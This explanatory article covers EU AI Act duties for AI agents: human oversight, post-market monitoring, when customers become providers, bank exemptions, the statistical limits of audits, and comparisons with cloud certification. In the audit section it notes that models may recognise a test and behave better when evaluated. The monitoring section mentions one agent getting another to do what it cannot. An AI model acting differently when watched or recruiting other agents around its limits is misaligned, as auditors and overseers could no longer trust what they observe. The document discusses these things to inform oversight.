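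The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign human oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. In an article on gaps in deployers' evidence, the IAPP warns that companies tend to offer an organisation chart as proof of oversight. It expects a named reviewer, a defined power to decide, a trigger for intervening, an escalation route and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

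**Monitoring after release.** According to the European Commission, a deployer that has reason to think a system presents a risk must suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay. The deployer must report a serious incident immediately. Organisations will find it hard to suspend a system as required if their staff, like many in ISACA's poll, don't know how quickly they could halt one.

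Providers have to monitor performance throughout a system's life and, where relevant, study how it interacts with other AI systems. That could include cases where one agent gets another to do something the first can't do itself. The European Commission's *Article 72* gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan, three months before the first high-risk duties begin. The article itself has not been postponed, but the rules that decide which systems are high-risk have been, so providers will probably have little to apply the article to before those duties begin.

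### When a customer becomes a provider

The Act's definition of a provider includes a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name, even for its own use. A bank that builds a hiring agent on a purchased model could therefore be both provider and deployer, in which case it would have to meet all five articles. Running an agent in-house gives a company more control over it, but also more legal work if the use is high-risk.

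Such a company would need help from the firm that supplies the model. Under the amended Article 25, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the two must agree in writing what information, technical access and other assistance the supplier will give. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. The amendments also allow fines for breaching this duty.

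A company may also change the purpose of a finished system that was not high-risk, for example by using a general office agent to screen job applicants. The company then becomes the provider. The original supplier must share documentation, known limitations and ways the system can fail, and allow access for testing, unless it clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Such a statement in the terms of use could leave the customer with a provider's duties but no right to the evidence it needs.

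Which regulator is responsible also depends on who developed the model and the system. If one company developed both, the EU's AI Office generally supervises it, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Office can order the company to give access to its system and explain it, which an ordinary customer cannot do.

### Rules for banks

Supervisors already examine how banks make and control decisions, and the EU AI Act is meant to avoid duplicating that work. A bank that uses a high-risk system to assess credit meets the deployer's duty to monitor the system by complying with existing EU rules on internal governance. It keeps the system's logs with the records that financial law already requires. The European Commission lists no such exception to the duty to assign competent people to oversee the system.

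The European Commission explains that a bank that provides its own credit system can similarly build the monitoring required by Article 72 into its existing arrangements, if they achieve equivalent protection. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but it assumes that the bank's general governance works for AI. That assumption may not hold, since, according to the OCC, Capital One's governance had not worked for the cloud.

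### What an audit can establish

An auditor can test a fixed control on an agent much as they would on any other software. If the gateway must refuse payments without an approved invoice, the auditor can submit such a payment and see whether it is refused. The auditor can also sample past approvals to check whether the named manager made them. Neither check establishes how the model will behave, which varies even on the same task.

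For behaviour, an auditor can give only a statistical answer. Suppose that an agent makes a harmful payment at a rate *p*. The chance that *n* independent tests all go well is

(1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>

To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, the auditor needs about 3/*p* clean tests, which is enough to bring this chance down to 5%. If the agent handles 300 test invoices without a mistake, its true error rate is probably below 1%. To show that it is below 10 in a million, the rate of harmful tool calls in the earlier example, the auditor would need about 300,000 clean tests.

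Even that result would hold only for the same model, the same tools and similar invoices. Attackers choose their invoices deliberately, so these may not resemble the ones in the test. Models may also recognise a test, which makes good behaviour during an audit weaker evidence than it seems.

Management certification establishes that a company has a process for finding and correcting faults, so auditors can reasonably answer that buyers shouldn't read it as a guarantee of good behaviour. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems themselves to be assessed, but for most uses in Annex III, including hiring, providers carry out the assessment themselves. Outside assessors matter mainly for biometrics and regulated products. The European Union's categories for designating these assessors include one for "emerging" technologies that lists agentic AI, so an assessor will need a specific designation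 to examine some agents.

Bandara and colleagues object instead that audit evidence goes out of date. They estimate that gathering it by hand takes more than 100 person-hours per audit, and a change to the system before the auditor sees the evidence can make it wrong. They want software to check controls continuously. The criticism is fair for agents, whose models and tools change often, but less fair to audits in general, because one form of SOC 2 report tests controls over a period of months. Continuous checks of settings, like posture management, also don't show what an agent does. Microsoft, which holds the certificate, says that organisations need to assess their systems before deployment, and also to see what those systems are doing and intervene.

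Others doubt that the usual records are enough for an auditor. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls fall short of the Act where people and AI share high-risk work. It attributes many serious failures to confusion over who was supposed to decide or check. Article 12 is worded broadly enough that regulators may accept less, but these logs do leave a gap in the evidence of oversight. For example, a log can show that a recruiter clicked "approve" on 200 rejections in ten minutes, but not whether the recruiter understood that the decision was theirs.

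### Certification in the cloud

Certification schemes and standards for cloud services took years to appear. Amazon began renting out servers in 2006, but the US government didn't set up FedRAMP, its programme for approving cloud services for federal use, until December 2011. ISO/IEC 27017, the international guidance on cloud security controls, followed in 2015, and Congress wrote FedRAMP into law only in 2022. The AI standard ISO/IEC 42001 came sooner, about a year after ChatGPT's release.

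ISO/IEC 27017 covers matters such as keeping customers' virtual machines apart, dividing duties between provider and customer, and removing a customer's data when the contract ends. Auditors usually assess it together with ISO 27001. FedRAMP goes further by approving individual services. In its established form, an independent assessor tests the service against controls from NIST's catalogue, a federal agency decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and the provider then reports regularly on vulnerabilities. Other agencies can reuse the assessment.

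An AI product can get FedRAMP approval as a cloud service. The approval is useful evidence about the product's servers, access controls and logs, but it does not establish that an agent on the service will keep to its task. An equivalent for agents would have to test a specific agent with a particular model, set of tools and level of authority. The test would have to be repeated whenever the provider changed the model, and other customers could reuse little of the result because most would connect the agent to different tools.
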